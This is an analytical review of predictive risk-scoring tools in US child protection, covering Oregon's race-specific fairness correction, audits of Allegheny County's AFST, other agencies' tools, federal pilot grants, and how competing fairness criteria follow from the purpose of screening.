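Oregon's tool followed Version 1 of the AFST in using two models. The developers trained one on screened-in reports to predict removal and the other on screened-out reports to predict, in Oregon's case, a later investigation. They used only child protection records and gave the models only the previous 18 months of a family's history, so a parent's old jail term could not raise a score, although it could in Allegheny.

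Screeners saw two scores from 1 to 4 for each child, plus the highest scores on the report. The developers kept the scale short because they feared that staff with a finer scale would set different cutoffs for different groups, such as 40 for girls and 50 for boys.

The child's race was among the more than 180 inputs. Oregon DHS argued that leaving it out would not remove bias, because other variables can stand in for race. For instance, if Black children have more past reports than other children, a count of past reports partly indicates whether a child is Black.

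### The fairness correction

Oregon's correction aimed to equalise false positive and false negative rates across four racial and ethnic groups. The agency counted a high score as an error if the predicted outcome did not later occur, and a low score as an error if it did.

The correction changed how the tool converted the models' predictions into scores, but not the predictions themselves. It used separate cutoffs for each racial group, so children of different races with the same predicted chance of removal could receive different scores. A computer search looked for cutoffs that brought the groups' error rates closer together, kept the scores accurate and stayed near the original cutoffs.

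To measure success, the developers compared each pair of the four groups, dividing the smaller false positive rate by the larger and doing the same for false negative rates. The lowest of the twelve ratios was the tool's "error rate balance". A value of 1 would mean identical error rates in every group. The correction raised the balance from 0.43 to 0.76, while the removal model's accuracy fell from 81% to 79%.

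| Group code | False positive rate, before | After | False negative rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BL | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| HS | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| NV | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| WA | 16% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| All children | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

Oregon DHS does not define the codes. BL, HS and NV presumably stand for Black, Hispanic and Native American, and WA may combine white and Asian children. The model's name isn't in the table either, but the rates fit the removal model if a score of 3 or 4 counts as high-risk.

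The correction would have flagged more Black children. Before the correction, the model had its lowest false positive rate and its highest false negative rate for this group, so balancing the errors meant making them more likely to get a high score. Of every 1,000 Black children who stayed at home, the corrected tool would have flagged 210 instead of 150. Of every 100 Black children who were later removed, it would have missed 29 instead of 36. For Native American children, the correction would have lowered the false positive rate and raised the false negative rate, but their false positive rate would still have been the highest of any group.

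Separate cutoffs can also make the same score correspond to a different likelihood of removal in each group. Oregon DHS did not publish removal rates by race, but suppose that officials removed 7% of Black children and 14% of Native American children. With the corrected error rates, about 20% of the flagged Black children would later be removed, compared with about 30% of the flagged Native American children, and a screener looking at a score of 3 could not see this difference.

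The agency explained briefly that it had consulted academics and chosen the definition of fairness it thought best matched its mission "to provide an equitable service array". A footnote adds that error rate balance accounts for both possible outcomes, whereas the alternatives it lists, including equal screen-in rates, predictive parity and equality in just one of the two error rates, account for only one or neither. This explains why an agency might prefer balancing two error rates to balancing one, but it does not connect the criterion to what an investigation is supposed to achieve. The footnote also does not mention calibration.

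There is also a technical problem with the published error rates, which appear to cover all 144,166 children in the historical data, although staff had screened in only 47% of them. Officials later removed 10% of the screened-in children and 4% of the others. Selective labels probably explain part of that difference. If staff investigated some racial groups more readily than others, the correction would have balanced errors that staff had helped to create. Coston and her co-authors showed in a simulation that equalising recorded error rates can make the real error rates less equal. Training two models helps with selective labels in prediction, but it does not solve the problem for fairness checks.

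### Why Oregon dropped it

Eleven screeners were the first to use Oregon's tool, and about 90% of hotline staff were using it by July 2019. According to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*, the agency expected that by December 2019 staff would investigate more high-risk reports and fewer low-risk ones, and that placements of children of colour would become less disproportionate.

The brief describes the correction more favourably than the technical report does. It says the correction improved predictions for every racial group, although the removal model had become slightly less accurate overall. It also says the correction would reduce racial disproportionality in outcomes, but equalising error rates does not guarantee that, especially for a group that the tool would flag more often.

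By April 2019, Oregon had merged its local hotlines into one in Portland and hired about 70% of the staff from outside child welfare. According to the brief, this would make the effect of any one change hard to identify, so Oregon would have struggled to measure the tool's effect in any case.

It contains no results, and every figure in the technical report comes from historical records. *Oregon Safety at Screening aggregate data* (Feathers, 2021) is a public records request for average scores and screening decisions by race, gender and disability. The published correspondence ends with a code for opening a secure message and includes no data.

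In May 2022, Oregon's child welfare agency told staff it would stop using the tool at the end of June. According to PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, an Associated Press story, the agency presented the change as a way to reduce disparities in who gets investigated. A spokesman said the tool would not work with the new screening process and declined to discuss any disparities behind the decision. He also told Willamette Week (2022) the agency had adjusted the algorithm to account for racial bias.

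So the record does not show whether the correction failed. The tool may have widened racial gaps or narrowed them too little, or the agency may have preferred another system after critical research on Allegheny's tool drew attention to Oregon's. Oregon replaced the tool with Structured Decision Making, in which staff follow written rules and definitions. Oregon DHS's *SDM® Screening and Response Time Assessment* (2024) is the hotline's manual for this system.

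### Other tools for screening calls

California's Department of Social Services paid for research on a statewide model for hotline calls but abandoned the plan in 2019, partly over concerns about racial equity. No screener used the model, so there are no effects to evaluate.

Douglas County, Colorado, introduced a model for its screening teams with the same prediction target and 20-point scale as the AFST. Eiermann and colleagues report that it uses 460 predictors and, unlike the AFST, leaves out parents' criminal justice records. The developers trained it on data from the rest of the Denver area. At the time the researchers recorded the teams' meetings, a score of 20 meant a 35% chance of removal, and a score below 9 meant a chance of less than 5%.

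Eiermann and colleagues describe the tool's impact in the county's own randomised trial as unexpectedly modest, which is consistent with their recordings of caseworkers. They do not report error rates by race, and it is unclear whether the county still uses the tool.

### Tools that review open cases

Other agencies use a model after they have decided to investigate, and a high score brings extra scrutiny to the open case. A false positive at this stage may lead to another review of the file rather than a first visit from an investigator.

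Los Angeles County uses its model to identify investigations that need closer supervision. The model predicts foster care placement, and the county set its threshold at the 10% of referrals with the highest predicted risk. Among referrals above that threshold, later removal rates were similar across racial groups, but error rates differed.

| Referrals involving | Removal rate, all referrals | False positive rate | False negative rate |
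|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 22% | 5.4% | 50.4% |
| Hispanic children | 16% | 2.9% | 58.4% |
| White children | 15% | 2.6% | 54.9% |

These figures imply that about 15% of referrals involving Black children were above the threshold, compared with 9% of those involving white children. They measure the model's predictions, so they do not show whether supervisors treated the families differently as a result.

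Illinois used Rapid Safety Feedback, a commercial tool from the nonprofit Eckerd, until 2017, when officials ended the contract because they found the tool's predictions unreliable. The Illinois version was meant to identify children at risk of death or serious injury. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) describes how the tool usually works. It estimates the chance that an agency will confirm maltreatment again within 12 months and flags every child above 50%. Caseworkers then review what they learned on home visits, and a supervisor independently reviews the file.

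New York City's child welfare agency uses the Severe Harm Predictive Model, which predicts physical or sexual abuse within 18 months. According to Eiermann, it flags high-risk children for the meetings where staff decide whether to confirm maltreatment and what to do next. Defector covered the city's use of AI in child protection in August 2026, in *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing*. It is unclear from the public record whether the model makes more errors about Black families than about others.

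Eiermann also provides the only evidence here that covers many agencies. He matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted open-case tools. Confirmations of maltreatment fell by about 1% overall. They fell among Black and Hispanic children, did not change significantly among white children, and rose among poor children and those at high risk. The effects varied by county.

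Fewer confirmations for Black and Hispanic children could mean that caseworkers had become less biased, or that they had begun to miss more maltreatment in those groups. Eiermann doesn't try to measure the tools' accuracy, so his results don't show which happened. Children were no less likely to have maltreatment confirmed again, which is disappointing because agencies adopted the tools partly to prevent repeated harm.

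| Agency | Decision informed | Prediction target | Figures by race | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Screening | Removal; later investigation | Error rates from old records | Ended 2022 |
| California | Screening (planned) | None put into use | None from use | Abandoned 2019 |
| Douglas County | Screening | Removal within two years | None in the caseworker study | Unclear |
| Los Angeles County | Supervision of open investigations | Foster care placement | Error rates for the top 10% | Listed as a user in December 2025 |
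| Illinois | Review of open cases | Death or serious injury | None from use | Ended 2017 |
| New York City | Review of open cases | Physical or sexual abuse within 18 months | Not settled | In use, August 2026 |

### How many agencies use predictive tools?

There seems to be no reliable current count of agencies using predictive tools. Eiermann wrote in August 2024 that agencies in 20 states had used them at some point since 2013. That total covers every stage from the hotline to returning children from foster care, and it includes agencies that had since stopped using the tools. It also counts a whole state when only a few of its counties took part.

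Two years later, StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reported that "only a handful" of agencies were using such tools. A December 2025 StateScoop article used the same phrase and named Colorado, Oregon, Los Angeles County and New York City. Oregon had stopped using its hotline tool more than three years earlier, so the list is weak evidence that the others were still using theirs.

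### Federal policy

The federal government now encourages states to adopt these tools. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which funds and oversees state child welfare programmes, set out its case in an issue brief, ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). It argues that most agencies rely on manual risk assessments that take a long time to complete and predict poorly, and that automated models are more accurate and consistent. (ACF's later grant announcement dates the brief to March 2025, but the brief itself is dated 5 March 2026 and draws on a meeting held in December 2025.)

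According to the brief, randomised trials and other studies show that the tools have the potential to improve safety, save time and reduce disparities. The word "potential" is about right for disparities, because the best evidence on them comes from Allegheny's before-and-after comparison, and the Colorado trial included too few Black children for a precise estimate.

On 28 May 2026, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilots, citing an executive order that directs it to expand states' use of predictive analytics. ACF's head, Alex Adams, said counties had tested promising uses and ACF wanted to extend them to whole states. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply.

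ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires agencies to test their models, monitor them over time, review their risk thresholds and consult families. ACF wants to see the models put to several uses, including hotline screening, flagging high-risk investigations and finding foster homes. Reviewers could award each application up to 120 points, including 40 for the applicant's capacity and experience and 10 for its evaluation plan.

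The notice asks applicants to show experience in reducing bias and dealing with "ethical and equity considerations", but it bars them, as far as the law allows, from spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. It does not say whether comparing a model's error rates by race would count as such research, so a cautious agency might avoid making the comparison. Neither the project requirements nor the scoring criteria name a fairness measure that a model has to meet.

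ACF funded ten of 21 applications. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026), a government notice from 13 August, lists Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each receives roughly $600,000 for a three-year project starting on 30 September 2026. Some will use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or paperwork.

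Adams told StateScoop that the models should support decisions and never replace the people who make them. He also said that other states do not have to wait for another round of grants, because ACF will cover half of certain costs. The Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) says the models will suit local needs but does not specify which decision they will inform.

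### Which tools get evaluated?

The agencies with published evaluations are not a random sample. Allegheny County had an unusually complete data warehouse and paid for independent evaluations. The Colorado county in Grimon and Mills's trial let researchers randomise access to its scores. Douglas County allowed cameras into its meetings. Agencies this open to researchers may also train their staff better or watch their tools more closely than other agencies do.

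The tools are related. Vaithianathan helped to build the AFST, her research centre helped to develop the Douglas County model, and the tool in the other Colorado trial closely resembles the AFST. Evidence from these places is therefore little help in judging a commercial product such as Rapid Safety Feedback, or a model with separate cutoffs for each race.

Selective publication could distort the evidence further. Suppose ten agencies adopt a tool, and the racial gap narrows by 3 percentage points in five of them because of it and widens by 3 points in the other five. If four of the agencies where the gap narrowed publish their results but only one of the others does, the published studies will show an average narrowing of 1.8 points, even though the average change across all ten agencies is zero.

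Nobody knows whether disappointing results about child protection tools tend to stay private. Oregon and Illinois dropped their tools without publishing an evaluation of the effects on families. One would expect this if disappointing results do stay private, but it is not evidence that the tools did harm. Controversy can also attract critical research, as it did in Allegheny.

The ten federal pilots could provide a less selective record, because ACF chose them before anyone knew how their tools would perform and expects all of them to share their findings. But they would have to report comparable figures, and with no common fairness measure, each state can choose the one that makes its own tool look best.

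## Do different fairness criteria reach different verdicts on one tool?

Different fairness criteria reach different verdicts on the AFST. In 2018, its developers audited the first version and found that the highest scores overstated the risk to white children relative to Black children. Eight years later, Rittenhouse and colleagues reported a narrower racial gap in investigations, but their figures show no narrowing of the racial gap in wrongful screen-outs by staff.

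### The developers' audit

Chouldechova and colleagues used the records they had held back for their corrected test to evaluate their copy of the first AFST and a possible replacement. The replacement was a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They tested calibration, compared how well each model ranked children within each racial group, and compared error rates at a cutoff of 16, their proposed new threshold for the mandatory flag.

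The copy of the AFST was poorly calibrated at the top two scores and at scores from 1 to 5. Among children who scored 20, half of the Black children entered foster care within two years, compared with 30% of the white children. A white child with a 20 was at about the same risk as a Black child with an 18. The random forest did better at low scores but was still miscalibrated near the top, where calibration matters most because a high score triggers the flag.

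The tool was therefore too harsh on white families by the calibration criterion. The developers said they might correct the scores separately for each race. If the county had kept flagging the same number of children, that correction would have flagged more Black children and fewer white children, widening the racial gap in flagging rates that critics already considered too large.

The audit tested the scores against removals, so it can't show whether the scores were at fault or officials removed Black children more readily than white children in the same danger.

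The other tests produced different results. Each model ranked children about equally well in most racial groups, and the clearest exception was children whose race was unknown. Yet at the cutoff of 16, the copy's error rates differed considerably between groups. Mixed-race children had a significantly higher false positive rate, which the developers thought could make the county seem to over-investigate mixed-race families compared with white ones. They found no strong sign of bias in similar checks by sex and poverty.

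### Where the criteria came from

The developers took their criteria mainly from research. They traced calibration to the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, which have long treated equal predictive accuracy across groups as a mark of fairness. Their practical reason for using it was that a score meant to inform staff should carry the same information whatever the child's race. They took the other measures from the debate over ProPublica's article on COMPAS. They wrote that whether unequal error rates are a sign of bias is "widely contested", and they left both that question and the question of which trade-offs to accept outside the scope of their paper.

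The paper lists the county's 2014 aims, including directing resources equitably to the most vulnerable, but does not derive a fairness criterion from them. The county did connect other design choices to its purposes. For example, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it set the threshold for the mandatory flag to capture as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse. It says definitions of fairness were evolving rapidly and that it tried to keep up with them.

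The closest thing to a fairness goal for the county's project appears in the first impact evaluation. One question Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince assessed was whether the tool reduced disparities "for similar children" of different races. Simply comparing screen-in rates would not answer that question, but "similar" is still open to interpretation. It could mean that the children have the same allegation, the same score or the same actual danger at home.

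### Three verdicts on the replacement

The county eventually chose a LASSO regression over the random forest. Vaithianathan and colleagues wanted a model that was easy to check, and a random forest is hard to debug once it is in use. Their other criteria included accuracy for the high-risk group, which they tie to the county's policy, and equal accuracy for Black and non-Black children, for which they give no reason.

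They compared the candidates by race using relative risk, which is the chance of removal for children on flagged referrals divided by the chance for other children of the same race.

| Model | Relative risk, Black children | Relative risk, non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.95 | 1.70 |
| LASSO | 3.10 | 3.20 |
| Random forest | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| XGBoost, another tree-based model | 2.54 | 3.33 |

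LASSO had the most similar figures for the two groups, although the random forest's confidence intervals also overlapped. Vaithianathan and colleagues concluded that the models were "not miscalibrated" in this sense.

But relative risk can be equal across groups even when a tool is not calibrated. Suppose 45% of flagged Black children and 15% of unflagged Black children enter foster care, compared with 30% and 10% of white children. The relative risk is 3 in both groups, yet a flagged Black child is much more likely to be removed than a flagged white child. Vaithianathan and colleagues noticed a slight difference of this kind. They write that, in every model they tried, positive predictive values by race suggest non-Black children's scores were too high compared with Black children's, as in the 2018 audit.

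The model's AUC was also about three points lower for Black children, and the published confidence intervals imply that a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. So three correct results lead to different verdicts on the same model. It treated the races alike by relative risk, was too harsh on non-Black children by positive predictive value, and performed worse for Black children by AUC.

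### Errors in the decisions themselves

A fair score does not guarantee fair decisions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 11,157 referrals from the AFST's early months, for which screeners had rated each child's risk and safety before seeing the score. Decisions followed those ratings much more closely than they followed the score. The developers concluded that fairness is a property of the whole process, not only of the model.

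Rittenhouse and colleagues provide the best evidence on the process, with error rates for discretionary referrals before and after August 2016. A false negative is a referral that was screened out and followed by a removal within six months. A false positive is one that was screened in with no removal in that time or, by a second definition, with no substantiated allegation. The rates below are theirs, and the gaps are differences between those rates.

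| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| False positives, by removal | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% | 5.8 points | 5.6 points |
| False positives, by substantiation | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% | 3.1 points | 2.4 points |

Every type of error became less common in both groups, but whether the groups improved equally depends on the measure. Staff missed about three fewer children's referrals per 1,000 in each group, so the gap in false negatives stayed at 1.5 percentage points. White referrals had a lower false negative rate to begin with, so the same drop reduced their rate by 22%, compared with 11% for Black referrals. The disparity therefore grew in relative terms, with the false negative rate for Black referrals going from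 2.0 to 2.3 times the rate for white referrals.

Neither reading is very certain. The study's p-values imply that the change in the gap has a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way, and that the rise in the ratio could easily be due to chance.

If removal within six months is the test of need, the gap between Black and white families in unnecessary investigations (false positives) hardly changed. The gap in all screen-ins fell by 3.3 points, but the gap in screen-ins without a removal fell by only 0.2. Since every screened-in referral either leads to a removal within six months or does not, the remaining 3 points or so must come from investigations that were followed by a removal. These became less common for Black families, more common for white families, or both.

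This arithmetic is approximate because the error table appears to start in 2013, whereas the screen-in figures start in 2010. The change in the false positive gap also has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so a fall in unnecessary investigations of Black families relative to white families could account for up to about half of the narrowing.

### What the percentages are percentages of

Like the false positive figures, the false negative figures of 1% to 3% appear to be shares of all referrals, not error rates in the standard sense. Of every 1,000 discretionary referrals in the study, 54 led to a removal within three months. Staff had screened in about 41 of those 54 and screened out the other 13, so a standard false negative rate would be near 25%.

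The two kinds of figure are related as follows, where p is the share of referrals that lead to a removal:

share of all referrals wrongly screened out = p × FNR

share of all referrals investigated without need = (1 − p) × FPR

A change in p can therefore look like a change in screening. Suppose staff miss 30% of the referrals that lead to a removal, both before and after an agency adopts a tool, while removals fall from 10% to 8% of referrals for some other reason. The share of all referrals wrongly screened out falls from 3.0% to 2.4%, although staff are no better at finding children in danger. Removals of Black children on discretionary referrals did fall over this period. The error table is also not adjusted for changes in the allegations, the families or the people reporting them.

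The study's regression results imply that staff screened in about 39% of white referrals and 47% of Black referrals once they had the tool. Combining those rates with the error table gives rough estimates of the standard rates for that period.

| Per 1,000 referrals, with the tool | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in, no removal within six months | 356 | 412 |
| Screened in, removal within six months | 36 | 55 |
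| Screened out, removal within six months | 12 | 27 |
| All referrals with a removal | 48 | 82 |
| Standard false negative rate | 25% | 33% |
| Standard false positive rate | 37% | 45% |

On these estimates, the 2.3 ratio in false negatives is the product of two differences, and most of it comes from the base rate. Referrals of Black children were about 1.7 times as likely to lead to a removal, and when they did, staff were about 1.3 times as likely to have screened them out.

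Black families also had higher rates of both false positives and false negatives. A stricter policy towards one group would normally raise its false positives and lower its false negatives. Because both were higher, staff probably found it harder to tell which Black families needed an investigation, at least when need is measured by removal. That would fit the model's lower AUC for Black children.

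However, an error of one percentage point in a screen-in rate would move the corresponding false negative rate in these estimates by roughly four to seven points, which could erase much of the difference between the groups. Removals also leave out children whose suffering goes unreported, so the true rates of missed children are probably higher for both races. The published figures aren't precise enough to make the same estimates for the years before the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues could resolve these uncertainties by publishing the standard rates for both periods.

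### When two definitions disagree about the same referrals

Among referrals scoring 18 to 20, false positives became more common when judged by removal but less common when judged by substantiation. This was true for both Black and white families.

The high-risk protocol plausibly explains this. It led staff to investigate more of these referrals, and many of the extra investigations ended with the child still at home. But some of them must have substantiated an allegation, since investigations that substantiated nothing became rarer. A county that regards removal as the only sign of need would conclude that the protocol produced more unnecessary investigations, while one that considers a substantiated allegation reason enough to investigate would conclude that it produced fewer.

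Investigators might also have begun to substantiate allegations more readily for reasons unrelated to the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked for such trends using mandatory referrals, where false positives rose under both definitions. They took this as reassurance that no county-wide change explains the fall in false positives among discretionary referrals.

This check may be weaker than it seems. The county had deleted most mandatory referrals from before 2015, but the study's totals imply that about 2,000 remained in the data. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, founded reports stay on file for years longer than unfounded ones. The surviving records therefore probably over-represent serious cases. If the error table includes them, false positives would look artificially rare before the tool was introduced, which would explain some or all of the later rise.

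Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the tool made both groups better off even if errors are judged by whether a child was removed. At low and medium scores, false positives fell and false negatives stayed about the same. At high scores, false negatives fell while false positives rose. They consider it unlikely that the harm from extra investigations of high-scoring families outweighed these improvements. High-scoring families may benefit from services even when no child is removed, and a missed case can mean serious maltreatment.

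That judgement is reasonable, but it depends on how much harm an investigation does. Wexler, who thinks agencies already investigate far too many families, would consider each extra visit more harmful. The argument is also about whether each group gained, and the groups could all have gained by different amounts.

### The verdicts compared

The first five rows of the table compare decisions before and after the county introduced the AFST. The calibration row describes the first model's scores and has no "before" figure. Only the change in the screen-in gap has a published confidence interval that excludes zero. The ranges for unwarranted disparity cover the values that are possible given the missing outcomes, and they do not include sampling error.

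| Criterion | Result | Verdict | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-in gap | 10.9 points, then 7.6 | Narrower, but still favours investigating Black families | Published |
| Unwarranted disparity | 8.8 to 10.4 points, then 6.2 to 7.2 | Narrower, with most of it remaining | Published |
| False negative gap, as a share of all referrals | 1.5 points, then 1.5 | No change | Calculated from published rates |
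| False negative ratio, Black to white | 2.0, then 2.3 | Wider, though possibly by chance | Calculated from published rates |
| False positive gap, as a share of all referrals | By removal, 5.8 points, then 5.6; by substantiation, 3.1, then 2.4 | Almost unchanged by removal; somewhat narrower by substantiation, though possibly by chance | Calculated from published rates |
| Calibration at a score of 20 | 50% of Black children removed, 30% of white children | Overstates risk for white children relative to Black children | Published |

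## Which fairness criterion follows from the purpose of screening?

When a tool meets some fairness criteria but fails others, an agency needs a reason to prefer one of them. It could start with the purpose of screening, work out which decisions serve that purpose, and choose a criterion that measures whether each racial group is getting those decisions. The choice then depends on the purpose, so equal screen-in rates make sense if a county wants to reduce the over-representation of Black families, but they do not follow from the goal of finding children in danger.

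### An argument from medical screening

Corbett-Davies and Goel expanded their case against general-purpose criteria in a 2023 version of their paper, written with three co-authors. One of their main examples is a blood test for diabetes, a disease that affects about 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans. If doctors test everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, they will test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans.

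To test 75% of each group instead, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients at fairly high risk would then go untested, while some white patients at very low risk would get a test they would be better off without. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that the change would harm members of both groups with no clear benefit to anyone.

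The same reasoning can produce a rule for screening referrals. Let r be the chance that a referral needs an investigation, b the value of investigating one that does, and c the harm of investigating one that does not. An investigation is worthwhile if:

r × b > (1 − r) × c, which is the same as r > c / (b + c)

If reaching a child in danger matters five times as much as sparing a family a needless visit, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. Race does not appear in the formula, so as long as b and c are the same for everyone, the same threshold is best for both groups, even if it produces unequal screen-in rates and error rates.

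Child protection is a harder case than diabetes screening. A patient who has a blood test bears the inconvenience and gets the benefit, whereas an investigation may help a child but burden the parents. Agencies also have a limited number of investigators, and people disagree about how to weigh the child's safety against the family's privacy.

Corbett-Davies and Goel use college admissions to study decisions of this kind. They imagine a committee whose members all want a well-prepared and diverse class but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. In a simulation with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them, they imposed several formal fairness criteria, including a causal version of equal error rates. Under each criterion, the college had to accept a class that was both less prepared and less diverse than another it could have chosen, so every committee member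 would have preferred to drop the criterion.

A county with two racial groups would have the same problem. It can set a separate threshold for each group, but keeping the total number of investigations fixed and equalising the false negative rates together determine both thresholds. The false positive rates will then match only by coincidence, unless staff deliberately decide some cases badly.

The proof does not cover equal screen-in rates, or equal false positive rates alone, because a county can meet either with two well-chosen thresholds. If people value a smaller racial gap for its own sake, equal screen-in rates could be a reasonable compromise. Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument is therefore strongest against requiring both error rates to match, and weaker against a county that openly decides to reduce over-representation and accepts the trade-off.

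### Four purposes and their measures

A county should count the children it misses and compare false negative rates across groups if it mainly wants to find children in danger, or do the same with false positives if it mainly wants to avoid needless intrusion.

A third possible purpose is to direct help to the families who would gain most from it. The relevant measure is then how much an investigation reduces the chance of harm to the child. The children at highest risk do not always benefit most, since an investigation that lowers one child's risk from 20% to 10% helps more than one that leaves another child's risk at 60%. This measure is the hardest to obtain because nobody can observe the same child's outcome both with and without an investigation.

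Finally, a county might want to reduce one group's over-representation among the families it investigates. Screen-in rates are then the obvious measure, although they leave out disparities in who gets reported.

### Moving 60 investigations

The earlier example of groups A and B shows how these purposes can conflict. Each group had 1,000 referrals, of which 100 in group A and 200 in group B needed an investigation. Suppose the county moves 60 investigations from group B to group A to make the screen-in rates nearly equal. It drops the lowest-risk referrals it had been investigating in group B and adds the highest-risk ones it had been screening out in group A. Of the 60 referrals it drops, 15 needed an investigation, compared with 6 of the 60 it adds.

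| | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 125 | 185 | 250 | 190 |
| Needed an investigation and got one | 50 | 56 | 100 | 85 |
| Needed an investigation and did not get one | 50 | 44 | 100 | 115 |
| Investigated without need | 75 | 129 | 150 | 105 |
| False negative rate | 50% | 44% | 50% | 57.5% |
| False positive rate | 8.3% | 14.3% | 18.75% | 13.1% |
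| Precision (PPV) | 40% | 30% | 40% | 45% |

The dropped referrals had a 25% chance of needing an investigation, compared with 10% for the added ones. These figures are consistent with a county that had been using the 17% threshold for everyone. After the change, the county screens out some families in group B at higher risk than families it investigates in group A.

| Purpose | Measure | Before | After | Verdict |
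|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find children in danger | Children missed | 150 | 159 | Worse |
| Avoid needless intrusion | Needless investigations | 225 | 234 | Worse overall, though better for group B |
| Direct help | Children in need who are reached | 150 | 141 | Worse, if every child in need gains equally |
| Reduce over-representation | Gap in screen-in rates | 12.5 points | 0.5 points | Better |

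The county misses nine more children in total, which counts against the change if the purpose is to find children in danger. Staff miss 15 more children in group B and six fewer in group A. If group B is the minority that the county wanted to treat more fairly, the figures become more equal, but staff miss more of the children the change was meant to help.

Needless investigations fall by 45 in group B and rise by 54 in group A, a net increase of 9. A county that wants as few needless investigations as possible would reject the change. A county mainly concerned about unequal intrusion might accept it, because the two groups' false positive rates are now close.

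For a county that wants to direct help, the table is based on the assumption that children in both groups gain equally from an investigation. The change could be an improvement only if children in group A gain more than two and a half times as much as children in group B, because the county would reach six more children in group A but 15 fewer in group B.

The change closes the gap in screen-in rates, but it may leave much of the over-representation in place. Suppose 40,000 children in the county belong to group A and 10,000 to group B, and each referral names one child. Before the change, children in group B were eight times as likely to be investigated as children in group A. Afterwards they are still about four times as likely. To equalise the rates per child, the county would have to divide its 375 investigations into 300 for group A and 75 for group B.

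Weighing the gains and losses together gives:

net effect = 6b − 15b − 54c(A) + 45c(B)

Here c(A) and c(B) are the harms of a needless investigation to a family in group A and group B, respectively. If both equal c, the result is −9b − 9c, which is a loss for any positive b and c. If b is 5 and c(A) is 1, the change is worthwhile only if a needless investigation does at least 2.2 times as much harm to a family in group B as to one in group A.

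Someone could argue that an investigation does more harm to Black families, because they have more reason to fear an investigator. The evidence from Michigan supports this only weakly, because the racial gap in foster care placement there was mainly among children at risk at home. Even if the harm is much greater for group B, the county would do better to drop the 60 investigations in group B and add none in group A. The added investigations would needlessly disturb 54 families to find six children, which is a net loss at these values of b and c.

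A county that chooses a fairness criterion without considering the purpose of screening could choose one that a lottery satisfies. If the county picked 375 of the 2,000 referrals at random, it would on average investigate 18.75% of each group, and the groups would have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. But it would find only about 56 of the 300 children who needed an investigation, instead of 150.

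### Different thresholds and the law

To move those 60 investigations deliberately, the county would have to use a different threshold for each group, much as Oregon did. US law makes this difficult for a government agency. As Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, courts treat government decisions explicitly based on race as suspect, and allow them only in limited circumstances to serve a compelling public interest. Their 2018 paper cited some college affirmative action programmes as an example, but in 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

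Green (2022) writes in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that antidiscrimination law would generally rule out replacing calibration-type criteria with other measures. Oregon's use of separate cutoffs does not show that a court would uphold them. A county could face a similar legal challenge if it corrected scores separately by race to improve calibration, as the AFST's developers once considered.

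A policy that never mentions race can also be unlawful under disparate impact rules, which apply in some fields, such as employment and housing. These rules prohibit only unjustified disparities. In 1971, the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with job performance. The disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the job.

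### Is an investigation help or coercion?

The values of b and c depend on how an investigation affects a family, and two ethical reviews of Allegheny County's models differ greatly on this.

The first, Dare and Gambrill's *Ethical Analysis* (2017), covers the AFST. It argues that the county should compare the tool's errors with those of the alternatives, because staff will make screening decisions with or without a model. It also says predictive models make fewer errors than any alternative, including very good professionals. That claim was too confident, since later research on the AFST did not settle whether the score or the workers were more accurate.

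Dare and Gambrill also suggest ways to make errors less harmful, which would lower c in the formula. The county could train staff to expect mistakes, let experienced workers use their judgement, and keep its interventions supportive and as unintrusive as possible.

They apply the same reasoning to race. They acknowledge that the tool may overstate Black families' risk if those families' records reflect biased decisions, and they compare this with predictive policing, where past searches of young Black men can lead a model to recommend more searches. But they consider the AFST less worrying because a high score leads to a closer look at the family's situation and an offer of help.

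One of their observations supports the idea that a closer look can reduce bias. Before the AFST, when the county required a field screen for young children, call screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children than white children. Among children aged seven and older, who did not need a field screen, they were more inclined to screen out white children. Yet the county relaxed the field-screen rule when it introduced the tool.

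Their defence depends on investigations being helpful, as they acknowledge by citing the principle that a screening programme needs an effective treatment for the condition it finds. They also warn the county not to use the tool as an excuse to cut resources.

The second review, *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* (Veale, 2019), covers a different model, which the county planned to use to offer voluntary services to families with new babies. Veale regards an investigation as the state using its power against a private citizen, even when an algorithm only partly informs the decision to investigate. His draft recommends that the county promise never to use that model's scores to start an investigation.

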